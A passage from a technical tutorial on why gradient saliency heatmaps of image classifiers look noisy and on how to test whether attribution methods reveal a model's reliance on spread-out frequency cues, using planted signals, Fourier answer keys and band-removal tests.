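A row of eight pixels shows why this happens. Suppose a layer shrinks the row to four values, and the gradient at those four values is 1, 1, 1, 1. The backward pass has to spread it over eight pixels again:

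| Operation | Gradient at the eight pixels |
|---|---|
| Average pooling in pairs | ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| Keeping every second pixel | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Max-pooling in pairs | for example 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The middle row is a constant ½ plus a wave of amplitude ½ at the highest possible frequency. The flat gradient now has a ripple as strong as its average and unrelated to the image. With max-pooling, the 1 goes to whichever pixel of the pair was larger, so the ripple becomes irregular and looks like static.

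*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes the general case. When a convolution moves $s$ pixels at a time, its backward pass inserts zeros between the gradient values. This creates regularly spaced copies of the gradient's spectrum at higher frequencies, which the convolution's filter then weakens but may not remove.

An untrained network has learned nothing, so noise in its heatmap can't be evidence of a learned feature. That is the strongest result for the structural explanation, but it doesn't account for all the noise in a trained network. A spectrum's slope is a single number, so two spectra can have the same slope even if only one has a peak at the frequency of a real cue.

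Networks without pooling can also produce heatmap patterns that come from their structure. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that processes an image in small windows, have a fine texture aligned with those windows. The paper bases this on visual inspection and does not measure it.

### Filtering the gradient, and what the tuning score can miss

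Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, applies a low-pass filter to the gradient before the attribution method uses it. The cutoff differs between networks and attribution methods. To choose it, the researchers try many values on 1,280 ImageNet images and keep the one with the highest average faithfulness score, $F=I-D$, where $I$ comes from an insertion test and $D$ from a deletion test.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the insertion and deletion tests. The insertion test restores pixels to an emptied image, starting with the ones the heatmap ranks highest, and averages the model's response over the steps to give a score $I$. The deletion test removes pixels from the full image in the same order and averages the response to give $D$. A good heatmap makes the response rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so $I$ should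 be high and $D$ low.

On a separate set of 1,280 images, the scores for ResNet50 were:

| Attribution method | Unfiltered | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SquareGrad (average of squared gradients) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients) | 0.36 | 0.35 |

RISE, which disturbs many regions at once, still scored highest at 0.41, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered gradient took less than one. On a Vision Transformer, the filtered gradient's score barely improved, from 0.09 to 0.10. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

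Both tests change pixels, so they can't properly measure reliance on a wave, even though these gains seem to favor the view that the discarded frequencies were noise. In the wave detector's gradient-times-input map with a black baseline, three eighths of the pixels have positive entries. Turning them black lowers the score from 197 to about −7,473, which would be a very good result in a deletion test. Nearly all of that drop comes from the black stripes that the test adds to a gray image. Even blackening a random half of the pixels changes the score unpredictably, with a standard deviation of about 40, more than twice that of the original image noise.

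Insertion tests have the opposite problem with a spread-out cue, because no small group of pixels can restore it. Suppose a blurred starting image has lost the 28-cycle wave completely, and each restored pixel brings back its share. A perfect ranking restores the crests and troughs first, so the first quarter of the pixels restores half of the wave's effect, the next half restores the rest, and the last quarter adds nothing. If the restored effect is plotted against the fraction of pixels restored, the area under the curve is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for a ranking that ignores the stripes. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce rankings that maximize this area, but for this wave even a perfect optimizer could not exceed 0.69.

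Now suppose a model gets half of its score from the wave and half from an object that covers 5 percent of the picture. An unfiltered heatmap ranks the stripes perfectly but scatters the object's pixels at random through the ranking. A filtered heatmap shows the object clearly and has no trace of the stripes:

| Heatmap | Area for the object | Area for the wave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
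| Filtered | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Anyone tuning the cutoff by insertion score would choose the filtered map, which removes the only sign of half the model's evidence. The filtered map can therefore score higher even when the model really does rely on high frequencies.

Muzellec and colleagues' own figures fit this pattern. When they repeated the tests with random noise in place of missing pixels, FORGrad improved insertion scores but not deletion scores. The plain gradient's insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score worsened slightly from 0.08 to 0.09. For gradient times input, insertion rose from 0.23 to 0.33 and deletion worsened from 0.08 to 0.11.

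They checked whether the faithfulness score favors smooth maps. Randomly placed smooth blobs scored −0.02 and the same pixels scattered over the image scored 0.04, so smoothness alone did not raise the score. However, a random blob is a poor substitute for a blurred map that is roughly centered on the object. FORGrad hardly changed the scores on a different measure, which compares attributions with the effect of removing random groups of pixels. That measure scored the scattered maps higher (0.31) than the blobs (0.14), so it is biased toward high frequencies.

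In a further test that avoided deletion, the researchers used the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. Removing high frequencies from the gradient made the predictions only a little worse, which is better evidence that much of the high-frequency content is dispensable. But the test measures total error, which could hide a model's reliance on one narrow band. For the wave detector, any cutoff below 28 cycles would remove the entire gradient.

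Attribution methods still use filtering. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, averages over small disturbances of the image to suppress what it calls "high-frequency artifacts". A filtered map may well be better for locating an object, but someone looking for a frequency shortcut also needs the unfiltered gradient.

### Irrelevant features that the network never removes

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) objected that nobody had tested the common explanations, including the claim that the noise accurately reflects what the classifier uses. The researchers replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps were still nonzero inside the patch.

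Their explanation is that a ReLU network doesn't sort features by relevance on the way to the output. Any feature that makes a unit's input positive passes through, and the gradient then flows back to it. In a second experiment, on 100 images with hand-drawn outlines, they switched off parts of the network's internal feature maps. Switching off the parts that covered the object affected the decision more than switching off the background. Yet object and background features seemed to pass through the layers about equally often, which the researchers judged by eye.

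The patch experiment shows that a gradient can be large where the training data held no evidence. Kim and colleagues call this "untruthful", which is too strong. The patch was identical in every training image, so training did not push the network to become insensitive to it. The gradient may correctly indicate that altering the patch would change the output, but it is a bad guide to what the network relies on, because the patch never varied in training. Kim and colleagues add that their result does not imply that all noise corresponds to irrelevant features.

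They also removed the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, retrained the network and measured its accuracy, where a lower score means a better ranking. Averaged over several amounts of removal, accuracy was 0.557 with the plain gradient's ranking and 0.556 with a random one, so by this test the gradient was no better than chance at finding important pixels. Their own method, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at any unit where activation times gradient falls below a threshold, and it scored 0.539. The test has the same limitation as insertion, because a pattern that fills the image survives the removal of many pixels.

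### Heatmaps that follow whatever stands out

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor can trust a heatmap that clearly highlights something. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. They measured performance as AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog above a random cat. Networks trained on the first set had clearly learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, since they scored 92 percent on similar images but 79 percent when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

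The heatmaps hardly reflected whether the watermark had been informative in training. With five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while its informativeness in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. Networks trained without watermarks gave it the most importance. The maps resembled the output of a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the model.

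Clark and colleagues then reversed the color scale so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The photographs carried the same information and the networks performed as before, but Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks that had seen watermarks in training. As with the wave detector, the result depends on which color is coded as zero.

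A second experiment in the paper used a cue that covers the entire image. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures in the training set. The resulting networks' AUROC fell from 97 percent to 64 percent when lightness no longer correlated with the class. But with four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel rose and fell with the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the network had learned.

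The study used one type of convolutional network and default settings, and it did not include the plain gradient, so it is weak evidence about what causes noise in gradient heatmaps. It is much stronger evidence that a bright region in a finished heatmap does not prove the model relies on that region, and that similar heatmaps from two models do not prove that both use the same cue.

### Weights that cancel a distractor

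A model can also have a good reason to give weight to a pixel that reveals nothing about the class. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain this with two features, which can be two neighboring pixels. Let $y$ be +5 gray levels in one class and −5 in the other, and let $\rho$ be a random change in lighting with a standard deviation of 50. Measured from their average values, the pixels are

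$$x_1=y+\rho, \qquad x_2=\rho.$$

The first pixel alone identifies the class only about 54 percent of the time, because the lighting is much stronger than the class signal. The second pixel alone carries no information about the class. Their difference, $x_1-x_2=y$, always identifies it. A model that computes this difference has a gradient of 1 at the first pixel and −1 at the second, so the heatmap shows them as equally important. The second pixel is a suppressor variable, which means it helps the model only by removing a disturbance from the first. If it picked up the lighting at a tenth of the strength, its weight would have to be −10, and the heatmap would show it as ten times as important as the first pixel.

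For a linear model, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data solves the problem. The result, which the paper calls the activation pattern, is the covariance of each pixel with the model's score. Here it is 25 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. Wilming and colleagues tested this on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal was on the left side, and a distractor overlapped it in the upper left corner and also filled the upper right. Unlike the activation pattern, the plain gradient, LRP, LIME and SHAP all gave importance to the upper right, where the classes did not differ.

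Suppression can easily produce noisy maps. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually share their lighting, so a network that detects a faint mark may subtract one pixel from the other to cancel the lighting, which produces weights that alternate in sign. The map then correctly shows how the model computes its score, but it misleads readers about which pixels carry information on the class.

Fourier coefficients make the two-pixel case easier to interpret. The transform of the pair is $F(0)=x_1+x_2=y+2\rho$ and $F(1)=x_1-x_2=y$. The model uses only $F(1)$, which does predict the class, and ignores $F(0)$, which the lighting affects. The transform helps here because the lighting affects only one coefficient. A watermark that varies in strength but always has the same shape would affect many coefficients together, and a model could use some of them to cancel others.

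### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to different expectations when an auditor changes the model or the images. Muzellec and colleagues carried out the first two controls for pooling and striding. The other entries are inferences from the mechanisms:

| Source of the noise | Untrained copy | Copy retrained with average pooling | Suspected band removed from test images |
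|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the pattern | Pattern missing from the map | Pattern usually remains | Predictions change |
| Pooling and striding | Similar noise | Less noise | Little change |
| Irrelevant features pass through | Noise likely | No clear expectation | Little change |
| The map follows salient structure | Map still follows brightness or edges | Same | Map may change more than predictions |
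| Weights cancel a distractor | Pattern missing from the map | Pattern usually remains | Predictions can change even if the band is the same in all classes |

The untrained copy is the easiest control to run, since it needs only new random weights and the same images. An auditor should compare the two spectra frequency by frequency, because comparing only their slopes could miss a peak. Testing several random copies will show how much the spectrum varies by chance.

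The copy with average pooling is harder to interpret. Averaging is a low-pass filter (+2 and −2 average to zero, for example), so the new network may have less access to fine patterns than the original. If the noise disappears, the reason could be a cleaner backward pass or the loss of a cue that the original used. A drop in accuracy on ordinary test images would suggest that a cue was lost.

A single gradient spectrum is too noisy to show a modest peak. For random noise, the standard deviation of one coefficient's power across images is as large as the mean. Averaging the power over 1,000 independent images reduces this to about 3 percent of the mean, so a coefficient with 20 percent more power than its neighbors stands out. The auditor has to average the spectra rather than the maps, because a wave whose crests shift between images cancels out when the maps are averaged.

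Some peaks will be structural, and an auditor can predict where they will appear. Zeros inserted at intervals of $s$ pixels create copies of the spectrum at multiples of $224/s$ cycles in an image 224 pixels wide. ResNet-50 halves its grid five times, so its artifacts can appear at any multiple of 7 cycles, including 28, the frequency of the wave detector. JPEG compression, which works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, can put a real pattern of the same frequency into the photographs. A peak at 28 cycles is therefore ambiguous until the auditor has compared it with the untrained copy.

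If the peak appears only in the trained model, the auditor should next remove that frequency band from the test images and check whether the predictions change. Of the three controls in the table, only this one tests the original model's decisions. If the predictions change, comparing the band's strength between classes in the data helps to tell whether it is a cue or a suppressor. If they don't, the model may still use the band when its other cues are weak, so the auditor should repeat the removal on images where the object is small, blurred or partly hidden.

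## Test the heatmap on a model whose reliance is known

The untrained copy, the average-pooling copy and the removed band help an auditor interpret noise in a heatmap, but they don't show whether the heatmap method would have revealed a spread-out cue if the model relied on one. Testing this requires a model whose cue is known in advance. Ordinary datasets don't provide a known cue, because the cues that matter most are the ones nobody has noticed. Researchers therefore add a pattern to the training images of one class, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the heatmaps highlight it.

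### Making the model use the signal

Adding a pattern doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. If every photograph of one bird species gets a watermark, the network may still identify the species from the bird itself, and a heatmap that highlights the bird could be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always revealed which animal was shown. Its creators expected correct heatmaps to highlight only the background, but a network trained on the images could also classify them accurately from the animals alone.

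Zhou and colleagues randomly reassign the labels before adding any pattern. With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability $q$ and otherwise gets the other one, so a classifier that ignores the pattern has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(q,1-q)$. At $q=0.5$, the original image content carries no information about the new label. The researchers then alter each image according to its new label. A model whose accuracy clearly exceeds this limit must be using the alteration. Luck is not a serious concern, because a classifier that guesses by coin toss has a probability of about $10^{-44}$ of getting at least 95 percent of 200 test images right.

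The answer key is the set of pixels that the alteration can change, taken over all classes together. It has to cover all classes because a model can also use the absence of a pattern. If one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other has it at the bottom, a model can recognize the second class by its empty top edge, and a heatmap that marks the top edge is then correct. If $R$ is this joint region and $s_i$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $i$, the score is the share of attribution inside the region:

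$$\mathrm{Attr}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}.$$

A model that relies only on the alteration should score near 100 percent. A random map scores the region's share of the image, so that share is the baseline.

### Five alterations of bird photographs

For the experiment, Zhou and colleagues picked pairs of bird species that a network easily confuses, such as two kinds of tern, and collected 1,200 photographs of each species. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from random weights. Each network got a random pair of species, random labels and one of five alterations, which appeared in only one of the two new classes. The last column of the table follows from how each alteration works:

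| Alteration | Part of the image | Main effect on frequencies there |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Weakens fine detail |
| Dimming | A central circle, darkest in the middle | Changes slow shading |
| Hue shift | A vertical stripe | Adds a slow color wave |
| Pixel noise | A vertical stripe | Adds power at all frequencies |
| Watermark | A rectangle containing text | Adds sharp edges |

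Seventy percent of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95 percent, including some for every type of alteration. The researchers then scored five heatmap methods on these networks: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None consistently put close to 100 percent of its attribution on the relevant regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent on regions that covered an average of 40 percent of the image. That is about halfway between a random map and a perfect one. In a single map with those figures, the average pixel inside the region would have 3.3 times the importance of the average pixel outside it.

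The results also depended strongly on the alteration, and the watermark was the easiest case. SHAP's score for it rose fairly steadily as the network's accuracy improved during training, and also rose with larger type. No method showed an equally clear trend for blur, dimming, hue or noise. Methods often detected the watermark's presence better than its absence, so a heatmap could mislead an auditor about why the network had chosen the unmarked class. Auditors can find large, legible text without a heatmap, so a method that works best on such text is of limited use to them.

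In another 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues let the birds carry some information again by raising $q$. Here the right share is less obvious, so they derived one from Shapley values. Suppose a model is always right when the signal is available, and right with probability $q$ when it has only the bird. The signal's contribution is the average of what it adds to nothing, $1-0.5$, and what it adds to the bird, $1-q$. The bird's contribution is the average of $q-0.5$ and zero. Dividing by the total gives

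$$\text{signal}=1.5-q, \qquad \text{bird}=q-0.5.$$

At $q=0.8$, at least 70 percent of the attribution should therefore be on the signal. SHAP's share fell clearly as $q$ rose for the watermark, but not for the other four alterations. That is a poor result for a method built to approximate Shapley values, although the calculation concerns accuracy over a whole dataset and SHAP explains single predictions.

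Zhou and colleagues' scoring is too strict in assuming that pixels outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. A network can tell a dimmed center from a photograph that is dark all over only by comparing the center with the edges. The edges help cancel the overall lighting, as the second pixel does in Wilming and colleagues' example. Similarly, the sharp center of a partly blurred photograph shows how much fine detail to expect in the rest. A share somewhat below 100 percent may therefore be correct for these alterations. It is harder to justify for a watermark, which a network can recognize without using the rest of the image.

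### Tag, stripe and blur when nobody knows the signal

An auditor usually doesn't know which region to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images, and each signal marked a single class.

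Adebayo and colleagues kept the original labels, so high accuracy couldn't prove reliance. They instead measured a "spurious score" on images that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the marked class. The score is the fraction of these images that the model assigns to the marked class once the signal is added. They call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A high score is direct evidence that the signal can decide the output, but it doesn't show that nothing else affects the output.

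Three reliability measures then compare heatmaps:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model on an image with the signal, against an answer key that marks only the signal | The heatmap finds the signal |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal model, both on an image without the signal | The heatmap gives no warning if the auditor never sees the signal |
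| False alarm | Spurious and normal model, both on an image with the signal | The heatmap looks the same whether or not the model uses the signal |

The comparison uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They also compared the normal model's heatmaps with the answer key. These are the similarities to the key on two of the tasks, where Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that lets only positive signals pass backward:

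| Task, signal and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, tag, spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, tag, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Bone age, blur, spurious | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds, tag, spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, tag, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dog breeds, blur, spurious | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

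On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the answer key slightly better for the model that ignored the tag than for the model that used it. The tag results look good without this comparison, so someone who had tested only the model that used the tag would have reported a success.

Blur had much lower scores, and the knee X-rays showed the same pattern, with 0.47 to 0.76 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.31 for blur. Adebayo and colleagues describe blur as a "non-visible" signal. It is also a frequency signal, because blurring an image removes its fine detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels multiplies a wave with $r$ cycles across a 224-pixel image by

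$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 r^2/224^2}.$$

At $s=2$, the weakest blur in Zhou and colleagues' study, a wave with 5 cycles keeps 96 percent of its amplitude, a wave with 28 cycles keeps 29 percent, and a wave with 84 cycles almost disappears. The model's evidence is the weakness of the waves with many cycles, and this missing detail isn't located in particular pixels that a heatmap could highlight.

The blur figures should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the answer key is a solid area, but a correct heatmap of a blur detector would probably show texture. The wave detector's striped gradient map, for example, would have a similarity close to zero to a uniform area, so a low score can result from the key rather than the heatmap. Second, the paper's appendix has another table for the bone-age blur model, with similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 labeled SISM-GT, which may refer to the same comparison.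 If so, the two tables contradict each other.

The cause-for-concern figures are even harder to interpret because there is no baseline for the similarity between two normal models. For the bone-age tag, the figures were 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods. That similarity is weak, but two normal networks trained from different random weights may also have quite different heatmaps, so the low figures may not be a useful warning.

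Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The median rating of the model that relied on a spurious signal was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned. It fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and were also given TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images, so the user has to suspect the right signal before TCAV can test for it.

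### Information in heatmaps that people don't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these measures are very hard to interpret and can't be compared between different types of explanation. They also found that the similarity index barely separated perfect artificial heatmaps, which had a known signal detection score of 1.000, from pure random noise, which had 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues, however, found almost no similarity between random images. The difference is probably due to scaling. SSIM includes small constants that prevent division by zero, and if the heatmaps' values are small compared with these constants, almost any two maps score as identical. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the heatmaps have the same scale.

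To find out whether heatmaps contain any information about a model's reliance, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They computed Integrated Gradients heatmaps for 70 networks of each kind and trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The divergence score is its accuracy on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing gives 0.5. The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated shapes:

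| Planted signal | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.799 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.831 | 0.996 |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.717 | 0.987 |

The last row matters most for spread-out patterns, because the noise covers the whole image. Even on noise-free 3dshapes images from other classes, the classifier was right 98.4 percent of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps for those images that would alert a person. On dSprites, accuracy was only 61 percent.

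This is good evidence that heatmaps can contain information that people miss. It is weaker evidence that an auditor could use that information, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that exact signal was already known. The two kinds of network may also have differed in more than their reliance. If the clean training set contained no noisy images, only one kind was trained on noise, and that alone could change its heatmaps. Clark and colleagues found such an effect with watermarks. Training on informative watermarks rather than none explained 3 to 26 percent of the variation in importance, depending on the method, but it hardly mattered whether the watermarks were informative or balanced. A fair comparison therefore needs a control model trained on images where the same signal appears equally often in every class.

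A heatmap may also influence which explanations people consider. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people example images and asked them to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in a new picture. Participants who saw LRP heatmaps for the examples were right 60.7 percent of the time, and the others were right 55.1 percent of the time.

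Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features the network responded to. With heatmaps, 83.9 percent of the features they named were ones a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or outlines. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6 percent, and participants more often named general attributes such as color and background. Because these are shares of a total, the heatmaps may have added mentions of body parts without reducing mentions of color, so the researchers call it unclear whether heatmaps draw attention away from other attributes. The possibility is still a concern for anyone looking for a faint wave, because no participant could have described one as a part of the animal.

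### Why a pixel answer key fails for whole-image signals

Zhou and colleagues require each alteration to be local, and Adebayo and colleagues' signals are local too. If a signal changes every pixel, $R$ is the whole image, and the score divides a sum by itself:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(R)=\frac{\sum_i|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}=1.$$

For the wave detector, the correct striped map, random static, a blob over the bird and a heatmap from a different network all score 100 percent. SHAP's 69 percent was informative only because a random map would have scored 40 percent.

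Planting the wave in one half of the image would make the score usable again, but it would test whether a heatmap can locate a patch of the wave with an edge around it, which is easier than revealing a wave that has no edge.

The solution is to define the answer key in a representation where the signal occupies only some of the components. For their darkened and brightened photographs, Clark and colleagues measured the share of importance assigned to the lightness channel instead of to a region. For a wave, Fourier coefficients are the natural choice because a wave that fills the image changes only two of them.

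Time-series researchers already use such answer keys. *FreqRISE* (2024) tests attribution methods on sums of sine waves similar to those of Vielhaben and colleagues. *FLEXtime* (2024) divides the frequency axis into 32 equal regions and plants signals in known regions. For images, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built four synthetic datasets to study which frequencies networks learn. A search found no image benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that combines random labels with a frequency answer key.

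### A recipe for planting a frequency signal

An auditor can build such a test by combining Zhou and colleagues' random labels with the planting methods used for time series. The numbers below are for 224 × 224 pixel images.

Three waves with different directions are enough, for example those at coefficients $(u,v)=(31,10)$, $(17,-26)$ and $(8,34)$. With their conjugate partners, they occupy six coefficients. None of these indices is a multiple of 7, so the waves avoid the frequencies where ResNet-50's striding and JPEG blocks can leave peaks. The waves have 31 to 35 cycles across the image. The auditor should repeat the test with slower and faster waves, since a heatmap method may do well in only one part of the spectrum.

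**Choose the amplitude and phase.** For a wave of amplitude $e$ and phase $\varphi$ in an image of $N$ pixels, add

$$\frac{eN}{2}(\cos\varphi+j\sin\varphi)$$

to $F(u,v)$ and the same number with the opposite sign of $j$ to $F(-u,-v)$. At two gray levels, $eN/2$ is 197, which is nearly four times the typical strength of a photograph's own wave at these frequencies. *CENDRe* (2026), which plants frequency bands in time series, draws a new random phase for each peak. With random phases, the wave brightens each pixel as often as it darkens it, so the average images of the two classes don't differ and the network has to measure the wave's strength.

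*CENDRe* also leaves out signals with several channels, because a convolutional network would too easily learn local shapes instead of the intended bands. For color photographs, it is therefore safest to add the same wave to all three channels.

The test can include **decoys**, which are frequencies that don't indicate the class. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) uses telephone dialing tones as the signal and mixes in up to four decoys. An image test can add three more waves of equal amplitude to a random half of the images in both classes. An attribution method that merely follows strong frequencies will score these decoys as highly as the real signal. The decoys are the frequency version of Clark and colleagues' balanced watermark.

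**Relabeling and training.** Each image gets a random label, and every image in one class also gets the three signal waves. The six waves can shift a pixel by at most 12 gray levels, so pixel values in both classes should first be rescaled to the range from 12 to 243. Otherwise some pixels will be clipped to black or white, which creates additional frequencies that reveal the class. The images should be saved in a lossless format so that compression doesn't weaken the waves. Training must not use random resizing, which changes the number of cycles, or mirroring, which moves a wave to a different pair of coefficients.

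The network may memorize the random labels before it learns to use the waves. If its test accuracy stays near 50 percent, the auditor can increase their amplitude and train again. If test accuracy reaches 95 percent, the network must be using some trace that planting the waves left in the images, but that trace could be a processing error rather than the waves themselves.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) shows how removing frequencies and adding them to other images complement each other as ways to verify a model's reliance. Its network identifies which image generator produced a picture. Accuracy held up when the researchers filtered out low frequencies but fell sharply when they filtered out high ones. They then combined the high frequencies of a generated image with the low frequencies of a photograph, another generator's image or a flat gray field. The added high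 frequencies still had a weaker effect after the researchers scrambled their spatial arrangement.

For planted waves, removal can be exact, because the experimenter has a copy of each image without them:

| Test images | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marked images with the signal waves subtracted | The network rarely predicts the marked class | It uses clipping or another processing trace |
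| Unmarked images with the signal waves added | It predicts the marked class at least 85 percent of the time | It relies partly on something else |
| Unmarked images with only decoy waves added | It predicts the marked class less than 10 percent of the time | It responds to any added ripple |
| Flat gray images with the signal waves added | It usually predicts the marked class | It needs the texture of a photograph |

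The cutoffs of 85 and 10 percent follow Adebayo and colleagues. If the third test fails, the network has learned a broader cue than the six coefficients, so the answer key is wrong.

**Score the attribution.** Let $a_k$ be the attribution of coefficient $k$, and let $K$ be the set of six planted coefficients. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(K)=\frac{\sum_{k\in K}|a_k|}{\sum_k|a_k|}.$$

A map with equal values everywhere scores 0.012 percent, since $K$ contains 6 of 50,176 coefficients. A map that copies the strength of each wave in the image scores about 0.1 percent, excluding the average brightness. Both scores are far below 100 percent, so the score can separate good maps from bad ones. For gradient maps, the auditor can take the Fourier transform of the signed values and score that. Grad-CAM can't pass in any form, because its 7 × 7 grid is too coarse for waves of this frequency.

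The auditor shouldn't expect a convolutional network to score perfectly on exactly six coefficients. A network that measures ripple in windows 32 pixels wide can't distinguish waves that differ by less than about 7 cycles per image, so a correct attribution will spread to neighboring coefficients. The auditor should therefore also score a wider key that includes everything within 7 cycles of each planted coefficient. This key covers only about 1.8 percent of the spectrum, so a high share of the attribution inside it is still clear evidence.

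Images with and without the signal need separate scores. In an image without the signal, the planted coefficients are weak, so any method that multiplies by the input will give them little importance, even though their weakness is the reason for the prediction. This is the same problem as the missing watermark in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

As a control, the auditor needs a second network trained on images with the same signal waves, but where the waves do not help predict the label. The images should keep their original bird labels, because random labels would leave nothing to learn, and the waves should be in half of the images of each species. The control's spurious score should be below 0.1. If an attribution method gives the planted coefficients as much importance in the control as in the first network, it is only detecting that the waves are in the image.

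Zhou and colleagues recommend such a dry run before developers interpret the model they care about. The people who will read the heatmaps should also take part. The auditor can show them pairs of heatmaps, one from the planted model and one from the control, in random order and without naming the signal, and ask which model relies on a hidden signal. Someone who guesses gets 15 or more of 20 pairs right only about 2 percent of the time. A reader who scores lower has not given good evidence that they can see this kind of reliance in a heatmap, even if they have a lot of experience with bird photographs.

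## Find the frequencies a model depends on by removing them

An experimenter who plants a wave knows which coefficients matter, but an auditor examining somebody else's classifier has to search for them. The simplest way is to delete part of the spectrum from the test images and see whether the predictions change. This requires no gradients or other access to the inside of the network.

### Necessary bands and sufficient bands

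Write $A(K)$ for the model's accuracy on test images that keep only the frequencies in a set $K$, and $\Omega$ for the whole spectrum. For a frequency band $B$, filtering can measure two different things:

$$\text{necessity}=A(\Omega)-A(\Omega\setminus B), \qquad \text{sufficiency}=A(B).$$

A band is necessary if accuracy falls without it, and sufficient if accuracy stays high when nothing else is left. Neither property implies the other. Imagine three models that separate two classes of images, where every image contains only a slow band and a fast band:

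| How the model works | Accuracy with both bands | Slow band only | Fast band only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the fast band | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Needs either band | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Needs both bands | 95% | 50% | 50% |

A test for necessary bands finds none if the model can classify with either of two bands alone, and a test for sufficient bands finds none if it needs both. An auditor should therefore run both tests. Each should be run separately for each class, because a ten-class model can completely lose one class while its average accuracy falls by less than 10 points.

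### What the early filtering studies measured

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, introduced Fourier filtering for this purpose. They deleted all waves beyond a radius of 11 from the 32 × 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. This removes about 63 percent of the coefficients, but people can still recognize the objects. They also tried deleting a random tenth of the coefficients. The table shows the error rates of three networks with 200 layers:

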